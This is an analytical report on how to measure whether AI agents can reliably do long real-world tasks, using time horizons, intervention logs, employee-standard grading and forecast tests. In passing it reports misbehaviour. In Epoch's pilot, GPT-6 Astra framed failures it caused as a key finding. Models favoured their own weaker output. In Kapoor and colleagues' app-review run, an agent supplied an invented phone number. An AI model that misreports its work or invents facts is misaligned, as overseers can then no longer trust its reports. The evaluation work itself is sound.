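The November figures count only unaided successes. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If agents completed 60% of such tasks in total, they would have completed fewer than 30% unaided.

The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the system works under direction and the announcement describes what it can do without stating how often it succeeds.

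Counting only the closes an agent gets right without help can understate how often it would succeed alone. When a bookkeeper explains a payment the agent is having trouble with, nobody learns whether the agent would have worked it out. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 closes right, 28 without help and 32 with it. Its success rate alone would be between 28%, if it needed the help in all 32, and 60%, if it needed it in none. The firm could narrow this range by randomly selecting some closes in which nobody may help, except to prevent harm.

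The number of interventions also depends on how people supervise. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in. A change in the number of approvals or interruptions therefore doesn't show that the agent needs more or less help.

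Within Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of progress because both measures improved.

Anthropic has since published a broader measure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It describes how work is divided between people and agents, so a tester can't convert it into a success rate.

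### Minutes in company use, hours on benchmarks

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a chart much like OpenAI's, covering a single period. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses both charts to compare company work with benchmark projections. It puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes in Google's work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. Projections from the models' general capability scores are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work.

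Part of the gap comes from the projections, which extend METR's trend beyond the range METR can measure. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 27 times Google's figure and 15 times OpenAI's. The company records include newer models, which would narrow the gap, but also whatever weaker ones staff were still using, which would widen it.

#### Experts work faster

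METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in its small comparison. If the company records use insiders' times, correcting for this difference would reduce Naam's gap from 33 or 41 times to between two and eight times. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten, which leaves a gap of three or four times.

The correction may not apply in full, because OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the estimates describe a typical skilled programmer, the correction closes little of the gap. Errors in the estimates also flatten the curve, as they do in METR's data, which shortens the 80% horizon.

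The correction can help reconcile the company records with the benchmark, but it doesn't bring the agent closer to completing the work that takes the current bookkeeper eight hours.

#### Some requests are ambiguous or impossible

Impossible requests lower a success rate just as faulty test tasks do. If 10% of requests were impossible, the measured 80% horizon on the October curve would be about a third of its true length.

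Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The objection is also much weaker for long tasks, because 61% of all four- to eight-hour requests would have to be impossible for OpenAI's agents to have a 90% success rate on the rest.

Ambiguous requests, such as the owner's for "the usual report", should stay in the count, because coping with them is part of the job.

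#### People change what they delegate

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 13% to 35% may reflect different tasks as well as better agents. The table shows how large the effect of changing tasks could be at an accounting firm that gives agents 100 closes each month, with success rates in brackets.

| | Tidy closes | Messy closes | Overall success |
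|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50 (60%) | 50 (10%) | 35% |
| October, same agent, staff choose easier closes | 80 (60%) | 20 (10%) | 50% |
| October, better agent, staff choose harder closes | 20 (80%) | 80 (25%) | 36% |

In the second row, the agent's success rate rises by 15 points even though the agent hasn't improved. In the third row, the agent has improved on both kinds of work, but its success rate barely changes.

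There is evidence for the move to harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's September report also found that its researchers increasingly delegated longer, higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still become messier. Researchers also learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, which has the opposite effect. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger.

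Comparing success rates on a fixed mix of tasks partly solves this problem. With March's equal numbers of tidy and messy closes, the unchanged agent would score 35% again and the better one 52.5%. This works only for differences the firm has recorded, and only if it still delegates some tasks of each kind.

The evidence supports Naam's claim that real use lags far behind the benchmarks, though the lag is probably several-fold rather than thirty- or forty-fold. There is weaker evidence for the claim that real use also improves much more slowly. This is true of the 80% horizon, but that horizon is hard to measure, and the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures grew at nearly METR's rate.

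### Grading agents like employees

Epoch AI avoided the problem of delegation by choosing the tasks itself and grading the results by the standard it applies to its staff. For the first edition, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

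Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that 65% is still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if an employee had submitted it. The unmet criteria also tended to be the difficult ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This is worse than stopping, because only someone who understands the experiment would notice the mistake.

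Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that in November none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, even though the two have nearly the same score on Epoch's general capability index. A projection from that index would have given them almost equal time horizons. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent approve its own monthly close.

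With only eleven tasks, an agent that fails all of them could still have a true success rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence. The selection of tasks also biases the results against agents over time. Epoch dropped a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that work. An employer that removes each task once agents can do it will always find that agents fail at the remaining ones. The employer should keep the removed tasks in the record, or at least report how many there were.

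The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, applies a similar standard to more work. It has 240 paid freelance projects worth $144,000, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects at launch. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 passed 16.1%, according to The Decoder. That rate covers only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators finished. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

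Growth from 2.5% to 16% is fast, but freelance projects aren't operational tasks. They start with a complete brief and end with a file. They also require visual skills that a bookkeeper doesn't need, so an agent that fails at architectural drawings might still be able to close the accounts. Epoch's tasks are closer to ordinary office work, and their result, with 82% of criteria met but no tasks finished, is a more useful warning for an employer.

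### Keeping a complete record

A company that already uses agents can collect better evidence than most of these studies, provided it records every task it hands over. Suppose the accounting firm has 200 suitable closes in a quarter, and its staff give 120 of them to an agent:

| Outcome | Closes |
|---|---|
| Passed without help | 70 |
| Passed after someone helped | 14 |
| Finished, but failed the review | 10 |
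| Abandoned, and finished by a bookkeeper | 26 |

Of the 94 closes that were finished, 84 passed, or 89%. But only 70 of the 120 closes the firm handed to the agent, or 58%, succeeded without help. Medical researchers likewise count every patient assigned to a treatment, including those who stopped taking it. Abandoned tasks are the most likely to go unrecorded, because a bookkeeper who gives up on the agent still has to finish the close and has no reason to fill in a form. The software should therefore open a record when the agent starts and keep it open until someone enters an outcome.

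The 80 closes that staff kept for themselves also matter, since they were presumably the difficult ones. The firm could pick 20 of these at random and have the agent do them on copies of the accounts. If the agent passes 5, its estimated success rate over all 200 closes is 45%. Repeating this every quarter would show whether the agent or the choice of work has changed.

Each record needs a few entries that nobody can reconstruct later:

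| Entry | When to record it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the state of the accounts | Before the agent starts | Lets a reviewer judge whether the task was possible |
| Expected human time, and whose time it is | Before the agent starts | People may call a task longer or harder once they have seen the agent fail |
| Who chose to delegate the close, and why | Before the agent starts | Shows changes in the choice of work |
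| Model, software and instructions | At the start and after any change | Separates a better agent from an easier task |
| Each intervention and the minutes it took | During the run | Distinguishes answering a question from redoing the work |
| Repeated or parallel attempts | During the run | Four attempts at one close are one task, even if only the best is used |
| Outcome, including a safe stop | At the end | An agent that reports a missing bank statement and stops has failed, but has done no damage |
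| Later corrections | After the next close | Some errors take weeks to appear |

Work that looks finished can also need correction soon after release. OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A log closed on release day would have listed all seventeen as successes.

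## Intermediate results that would show progress

A full test of the eight-hour claim takes more than 2,000 hours of skilled work, so testers need smaller tests that show whether agents are getting closer to meeting it. The 50% horizon, which most people follow, can grow quickly while the success rate on ordinary tasks hardly changes.

### What a longer 50% horizon can hide

Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest case. In late 2025 its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models, as The Decoder noted. Four months earlier, GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*. Two horizons are enough to fix METR's curve for a model, and the curve then gives its success rate at any length:

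| Human time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

The 50% horizon doubled, but most of the gain was on tasks longer than an hour, so someone who wanted to hand over ten-minute tasks without checking the results had no reason to switch models.

The 80% figure may have been too low. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant compared the model with Grok 4, which previously had the widest gap between 50% and 80% horizons. Grok 4 had failed tasks that take people two seconds or two minutes. The participant wondered whether a Claude model that passed every task shorter than a minute would have had a far longer 80% horizon. Barry's later experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 supports this idea, since removing the failures on short tasks almost doubled that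 model's 80% horizon. The discussion also mentions weak results on tasks of two to four hours, mostly in cybersecurity.

So the true gap between the two models at 80% may have been larger than two minutes, but nobody could have learned this from the 50% horizon.

### Marcus's objection

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a graph requiring only 50% success does not address at all. He noted that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. He also guessed that the model would pass fewer than 20% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps fewer than 10%. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, later passed 16.1% of them, so his caution about work outside software was reasonable.

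The case for the 50% horizon is that it can be measured most precisely. If a tester runs n independent tasks close to the horizon for success rate p, and already knows the curve's slope β, the standard error of the horizon's natural logarithm is

1 / (β · √(n · p · (1 − p)))

A task gives the most information about a time horizon when p(1 − p) is largest, where p is the probability of success, and that happens at 50%. With 60 tasks and a slope of 0.84, the typical error is a factor of 1.4 for a 50% horizon and 1.7 for a 90% horizon. Matching the precision of the 50% horizon takes 2.8 times as many tasks for a 90% horizon and 25 times as many for a 99% horizon. Faulty tasks make the difference larger.

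Marcus's "at all" is too strong. If models share a slope, as the results of Nguyen and Fithian suggest, every horizon grows in proportion to the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon barely moved during 2025, but it eventually rose, reaching about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview by Naam's reading of METR's chart. A longer 50% horizon is therefore a good reason to test models at 90% reliability, though it is a poor substitute for that test.

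Marcus is also right that METR's tasks could still measure horizons at higher success rates after they had become too easy to measure the 50% horizon. METR's warning applies to horizons above 16 hours. A 90% horizon of an hour or two is well within the range its suite covers, and the difficulty there is finding enough sound tasks of about that length.

### Six results between the milestones

The table lists a sequence of tests with proposed thresholds. Each test uses one run per task, and the operational tasks follow the same selection and scoring rules as the monthly close. The less strict thresholds in the middle of the table don't establish a success rate with 95% confidence, but they help a tester decide whether to run the next, more expensive test.

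| Result | Proposed threshold | What it rules out | Where agents stand in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at one hour, well-specified tasks | At most 3 failures in 76 tasks | The agent can do hard tasks but often slips on ordinary ones | Probably reached in software, judging by fitted curves |
| 90% at one hour, operational tasks | At most 3 failures in 76 tasks | The agent depends on clear instructions and an automatic scorer | Not shown; OpenAI's figures imply about 63% in its own research work |
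| 90% at two hours, then at four | At least 54 successes in 60 tasks at each length | Small errors accumulate faster than the agent repairs them | Not shown; 46% on OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks |
| 80% at eight hours | At least 48 successes in 60 tasks | Something new goes wrong in the second half of the day | Not shown; 35% on OpenAI's four- to eight-hour tasks |
| 90% at eight hours, unseen tasks | At most 11 failures in 179 tasks | The developer tuned the agent to familiar tasks | Not shown; no model met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task, as Hong found |
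| The same in live use | At most 11 failures in 179 consecutive tasks, with every intervention or abandoned task counted as a failure | Success depends on the tester's conditions or on help from staff | Not shown |

The first entry is inferred, because METR doesn't report a 90% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's horizons are roughly 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, which implies a 90% horizon of just under two hours. Using the earlier slope of 0.84 instead gives 70 minutes. Newer models should do better. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week on METR's updated suite. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the same slope gives a 90% horizon of about three hours and an 80% horizon of just under eight.

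Agents may thus be close to the fourth line of the table on well-specified software tasks, but no published result shows that they have passed the second line on operational work.

#### Why the kind of work changes before the length

The sequence moves to operational work while tasks are still one hour long because changing the kind of work may raise the failure rate more than lengthening the tasks. On the curve with a 40-hour horizon, an agent fails 4% of one-hour tasks and 21% of eight-hour tasks, about five times as many. In OpenAI's work, agents fail an estimated 37% of one-hour tasks, about nine times as many as on the curve. Part of that difference probably comes from how the human times were estimated, as Naam's comparison showed. Even so, a tester who lengthened the software tasks first could do a lot of testing without learning whether an agent can handle a vague request.

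This gap might last because developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this training method works well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Some mistakes in a monthly close appear only in the following month.

One-hour operational tasks are easy to find in the accounts. For instance, the agent could start from a ledger with twelve unexplained payments, ask colleagues about them, and record each one correctly. This task takes the bookkeeper an hour and involves other people, and guessing can do lasting damage.

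Answering questions about spreadsheets is related to such work but simpler. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. The test requires a model to pick the right figures from real spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. The model's average success rate on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5%, if it always succeeds on some questions and never on the others, and 91% (the fifth root of 62.5%), if every question is equally hard. Even under the most favourable assumption, GPT-6.2 Astra would barely reach 90% on these questions, which involve no colleagues and no irreversible steps.

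#### What each length predicts about the next

With a slope of 0.84, an agent that has just reached 90% at one length should have these success rates at the others:

| 90% horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| 2 hours | 94% | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 97% | 94% | 90% | 83% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

An agent ready for the eight-hour test should therefore fail only about one in fifty one-hour tasks, which is why the proposed one-hour threshold is strict. An agent with a 98% success rate passes it more than nine times out of ten, while an agent at exactly 90% passes about one time in twenty.

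The table also shows that an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks adds little evidence if the agent has already reached 90% on four-hour tasks. Such an agent should complete 83% of the eight-hour tasks on this curve, or 81% if the hazard rate is constant. If it completes only 60%, the longer tasks contain a difficulty that the shorter ones lacked.

#### Which steps a tester could skip

The earlier results are unnecessary if an agent passes the 179-task test on unseen eight-hour work. They save money when an agent is going to fail, and they help explain the failure. A confident developer could go straight from one-hour operational tasks to 60 eight-hour tasks, skip the two- and four-hour tests if the agent completes 57 of them, and use those tests to find out at what task length the success rate drops if it completes only 35.

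The two-hour test is the easiest to leave out, because it differs so little from the tests just before and after it. The software test is also optional for a company that only wants its accounts done, since a good bookkeeping agent may be a poor programmer. It is still useful as an easy screen, because software tasks already exist and a program can score them.

Live use can't be skipped. Nor can the one-hour operational test be replaced by a longer software test, however impressive the result.

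### How success fell with length in ten open models

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested how success changes with task length when agents repeat each task. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided equally into four groups by estimated human time. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two versions of the surrounding software, for 23,392 completed runs. The table gives the average success rate per run for some of the models with the simpler version.

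| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks but fourth on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest. A tester who chose an agent by its short-task score could easily choose the wrong one for long tasks, which is a good reason to test at several lengths.

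The kind of work mattered even more. With partial credit, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task of 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only 4 to 8 actions, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Parts of the monthly close resemble document processing, so two hours of matching payments may take an agent relatively few actions.

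The absolute success rates should be treated with caution. The human times are estimates, and the researchers checked them against their own times on only a sample of tasks. Taken literally, the results would give DeepSeek V3 an 80% horizon of about two hours, roughly five times what METR first measured for GPT-5, so the study's scale is clearly not the same as METR's. The study also left out the strongest commercial models and limited each run's steps and the amount of text the model could read. Those limits probably affected the longest tasks most.

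The researchers define pass^3 and ran every task three times, but their main results are averages over single runs. They instead report how much the variance of success across tasks grows with task length, and find that it grows most for the strongest models. This follows largely from the averages. The variance p(1 − p) is larger at a success rate of 83% than at 93%, and the ratio between the two comes close to the reported values without any information about repeated runs. Anyone could calculate pass^3 from the published run data.

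Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk, but this conclusion depends on how many steps they assume longer tasks take. For Qwen3 30B, they assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes take four times as many steps as tasks in the shortest group. This predicts a 33% success rate, and they observed 22%. But even a 30-minute task takes people six times as long as a five-minute one. With six times as many steps, the predicted rate would be 19%, slightly below the observed rate. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute about hazard rates.

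One recommendation is to divide long tasks into short ones, which could, by one estimate, raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from about 80% towards the 93% it achieves on the shortest. But that estimate applies to each part separately. If a task has three parts that must all succeed, a 93% success rate on each gives about 80% overall, the same as before the task was divided.

In a trial run of such tests, some free services reached their daily limits after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated the models' overall success rates by up to 15%. Running the tasks in random order would avoid this. The researchers also gave the agents a notepad for remembering things, which seemed to help two models slightly on shorter tasks. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, it helped none of the ten models and made six worse. A tester should therefore repeat the longer tests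 after any change to the agent's software, even if the change improved results on the short ones.

### Signs that should move early

Four other measurements can improve before an agent passes the next test. The thresholds are again proposals.

| Sign | Recent figure | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 25% for Claude Mythos Preview | At least 30% for two successive models on one suite |
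| Tasks the agent never solves in six runs | About a third for GPT-5, near its 50% horizon | Under 5% at the length being tested |
| Planted faults without an error message that the agent repairs in time | Agents treated the result as a problem in 59% of Kraishan's trials | 90% repaired before an irreversible step |
| Tasks with any intervention | An average of 3.3 interventions per session at Anthropic in December 2025 | Under 10% of tasks, with no drop in success |

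When the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon, the curve is getting steeper, and the 90% horizon grows faster still. The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview appears to fit this pattern, though the comparison uses rough figures from two versions of METR's suite. In the figures derived from OpenAI's internal work, the 80% horizon instead fell from about 25% of the 50% horizon in March to 12% in October, though that estimate is also very uncertain.

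Tasks that an agent never solves limit its average success rate, just as faulty tasks do. Six failures in a row don't prove that an agent can't do a task, since an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs 53% of the time. The tester should also count the tasks that the agent solves every time, because an agent that starts occasionally solving tasks it used to always fail gets a longer 50% horizon but may still be far from dependable.

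Better fault repair should improve success on tasks of every length. Kwa and colleagues attributed much of the growth in time horizons up to early 2025 to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. The proposed repair rate of 90% is enough for 90% reliability on eight-hour tasks only if the agent makes no more than about one serious error per close.

The average number of interventions per session can fall a long way before many sessions need none. If interventions happened at random with an average of 3.3 per session, only 4% of sessions would have none. Raising that share to 90% would require an average of about 0.1. Real interventions cluster in difficult sessions, so the share of sessions without any is probably higher than 4%, which is a reason to count intervention-free sessions directly.

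All four signs can also improve because the tasks got easier, so the tester needs to run old and new agents on the same tasks. This can be difficult because old agents may no longer be available. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved to its larger task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A tester who expects to change the tasks should keep the current agent's runs and run that agent on the new tasks while it is still available.

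### Predicting the next length

A correct forecast is the strongest evidence that someone understands an agent's reliability. Before running the eight-hour tasks, the tester fits a curve to the results at one, two and four hours and publishes the success rate it predicts at eight hours, with a range. The tester also fixes the tasks and scoring rules beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them to match the forecast.

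If an agent completed 97% of one-hour accounting tasks, 94% of two-hour tasks and 90% of four-hour tasks, extending the fitted curve would give about 83% at eight hours, or 50 of 60 closes. If the curve were known exactly, the number of successful closes would fall between 44 and 55 about 95% of the time. With the curve estimated from only 179 tasks at each shorter length, that range would widen to roughly 40 to 58.

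If the agent completes only 33 closes, the forecast has failed. Either its errors build up during the day or the full closes contain a kind of work that the shorter tasks lacked. The tester can find out which by dividing the same closes into parts. The forecast would also fail if the agent completed 60. That would be good for the accounting firm, but it would mean that the curve doesn't describe this agent and shouldn't be used to predict how it will do on a week-long year-end close.

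A tester can compare forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the agent completes 50 of 60 closes, a forecaster who gave each an 83% chance scores 0.139, and one who gave each 61% scores 0.189. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Nguyen and Fithian used scores with this property to compare curves for METR's data, repeatedly fitting each curve to four fifths of the data and predicting the rest. A tester could instead fit the curves only to tasks shorter than four hours and predict all the longer ones, which would be a harder test and more relevant to eight-hour tasks.

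Recent forecasts of when a horizon will be reached have had mixed results. In August 2025, tdko noted that the faster-than-exponential curve from the *AI 2027* scenario projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 27 minutes when the year ended, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours the following May, only months later than the curve had projected.

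In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being above 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had made more than half the doublings needed to reach 24 hours. If the working week that Faisal reports is a 50% horizon, the best models are now at about the top of Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range.

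Forecasts of when agents will handle longer tasks reliably depend on how fast developers will improve their models and how a given agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, both of which are uncertain. Testing an existing agent on the next task length measures only the fall in its success rate, and produces results within weeks. If a curve fitted to tasks of up to four hours badly mispredicts the agent's success rate at eight hours, there is little reason to trust that curve to convert a 50% horizon into a claim of 90% reliability.

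## Telling sustained capability from a demonstration

Reports of very long agent runs usually describe a single success. In 2026, agents wrote a compiler, a web browser and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each was a demonstration, meaning a success under conditions its presenters chose or supported. An employer needs sustained capability, meaning success at a stated rate, over time, without unplanned help, on work the agent's makers did not choose.

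Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that what an agent can do once, with a generous budget and some help with incidental obstacles, may soon be common. A single success can therefore give companies and governments an early warning, though it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

### Six ways a true success can mislead

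| What can mislead | Question to ask | Record that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The best of many runs | How many runs did the developer start, including abandoned ones? | The software's own list of every run, with start times |
| A task chosen afterwards | Who chose the task, and when? | A dated task list from before the first run |
| An agent tuned to the task | What did the developer build or change for this task? | The version history of the software and instructions, and results on tasks the developer had never seen |
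| Quiet human rescue | Who stepped in, and would a customer get the same help? | A log of every hint, repair and restart, with the minutes each took |
| Unusual spending | What did all the runs cost, including the failed ones? | The project's usage bills |
| A model nobody else can use | Can a customer run the same version today? | The exact model version and the date it went on sale |

An agent that closes a difficult company's accounts correctly 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten runs. Choosing which task to report after the runs has a similar effect. If the agent has a 10% chance of success with each of twelve clients that trade in foreign currencies, it has a 72% chance of succeeding with at least one. After one success, its developer can truthfully announce that it has closed the books of a company that trades in foreign currencies.

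Tuning to public tasks is harder to detect. Mercor, a data company, published an extension of Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.5% on the original tasks and 47.5% on Mercor's. GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.6 each scored almost 40 points lower on Mercor's. Developers may have tuned these models to the public tasks, but Mercor's tasks may also be harder. Timing people on both sets would help show whether they are.

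Kapoor and colleagues' own experiment is a good model for recording human help. They asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's requirements or flaws in the test setup, and once because the agent couldn't find credentials it already had. "Five interventions" and "one avoidable intervention" are both fair descriptions of this run, so a reader needs the full list. The researchers also disclosed two dry runs and about eight hours of setup work. The agent gave Apple an invented phone number, which nobody noticed until a later review of the logs.

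The run cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that went to developing and submitting the app. Most of the rest went to checking every few minutes whether Apple had approved it. Everyday use can be expensive too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

### Two long runs of 2026

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng designed with colleagues at Columbia University.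 DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, credits it with making the proof possible.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

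| Question | Fermat proof | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts? | Several failed before the successful run; no count | Earlier Claude models had tried the same project; no count for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Who chose the task, and when? | Anthropic's team, before the run | Carlini, who had already used it to test earlier models |
| What did people build for it? | New agent software based on Prove2Me | Tests and feedback for the agents, some of them added during the project |
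| What help did people give? | Occasional advice on priorities, but no mathematics | Changes to the tests when the agents got stuck; no count |
| What did it cost? | About six billion output tokens; no price | Just under $20,000 |
| Which model? | An internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives the price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the output of the Fermat run would have cost $300,000. Input tokens could have added a lot, since Carlini's agents read about 14 tokens for each one they wrote. Kevin Buzzard received £1 million for a five-year project to formalise the theorem, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

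A checked proof is correct however many attempts failed before it, but the missing count of failures makes it harder to predict whether the next theorem would go as well. Anthropic provides some evidence on this from a smaller experiment, in which agents on three personal Claude subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. Customers can buy those subscriptions, so this result shows more about what customers could do than the larger run does.

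Even a formal checker can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* lists two external checkers that also accepted the agents' proof, so the result doesn't rest on Lean alone. The same source credits other projects for 106 files that the agents adapted.

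Carlini said the compiler project was meant to find out what models can only just achieve. The published limitations are substantial. The compiler relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generates runs more slowly than code from GCC with all optimisations off. Fixing one fault often broke something else.

The human help is easier to overlook. At one point all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the files with GCC, which let each agent work on a different bug. He didn't change the agents' compiler himself, but he worked out why they were stuck and removed the obstacle. In a test of the monthly close, that would count as an intervention.

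Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed about the compiler because it was unclear what the project was meant to measure. The project was impressive as a test of long, well-defined work, but less impressive as software for others to use. Some users complained that the compiler couldn't compile a "Hello, World" program without adjustments.

Readers can also misjudge how much of a demonstration was built from existing material. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, said its agents had built a web browser from scratch in six days. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reports that the project took a few weeks and that its code draws on existing components, including Mozilla's Servo browser engine.

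### Retries and checks that belong to the product

A test can fairly give an agent several attempts if every customer gets the same retries. For example, an accounting product could let the agent try to close the month's books up to three times, each time on a fresh copy, and have a separate program check each result. The product would send reminders and lock the month only after the checker accepted a result. A tester should count this whole sequence as one run, with its total time and cost. Nobody who knows the correct accounts may choose among the attempts.

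Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. Each try then has three possible outcomes:

accepted and right: 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%

accepted and wrong: 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%

rejected: 35%

The second try happens only if the checker rejects the first, and the third only if it rejects the first two. If the tries are independent, the chances of accepting a correct result and of accepting a wrong one are both multiplied by 1 + 0.35 + 0.35², or about 1.47. About 84% of closes end up correct, 12% reach the client with errors, and 4% remain unresolved.

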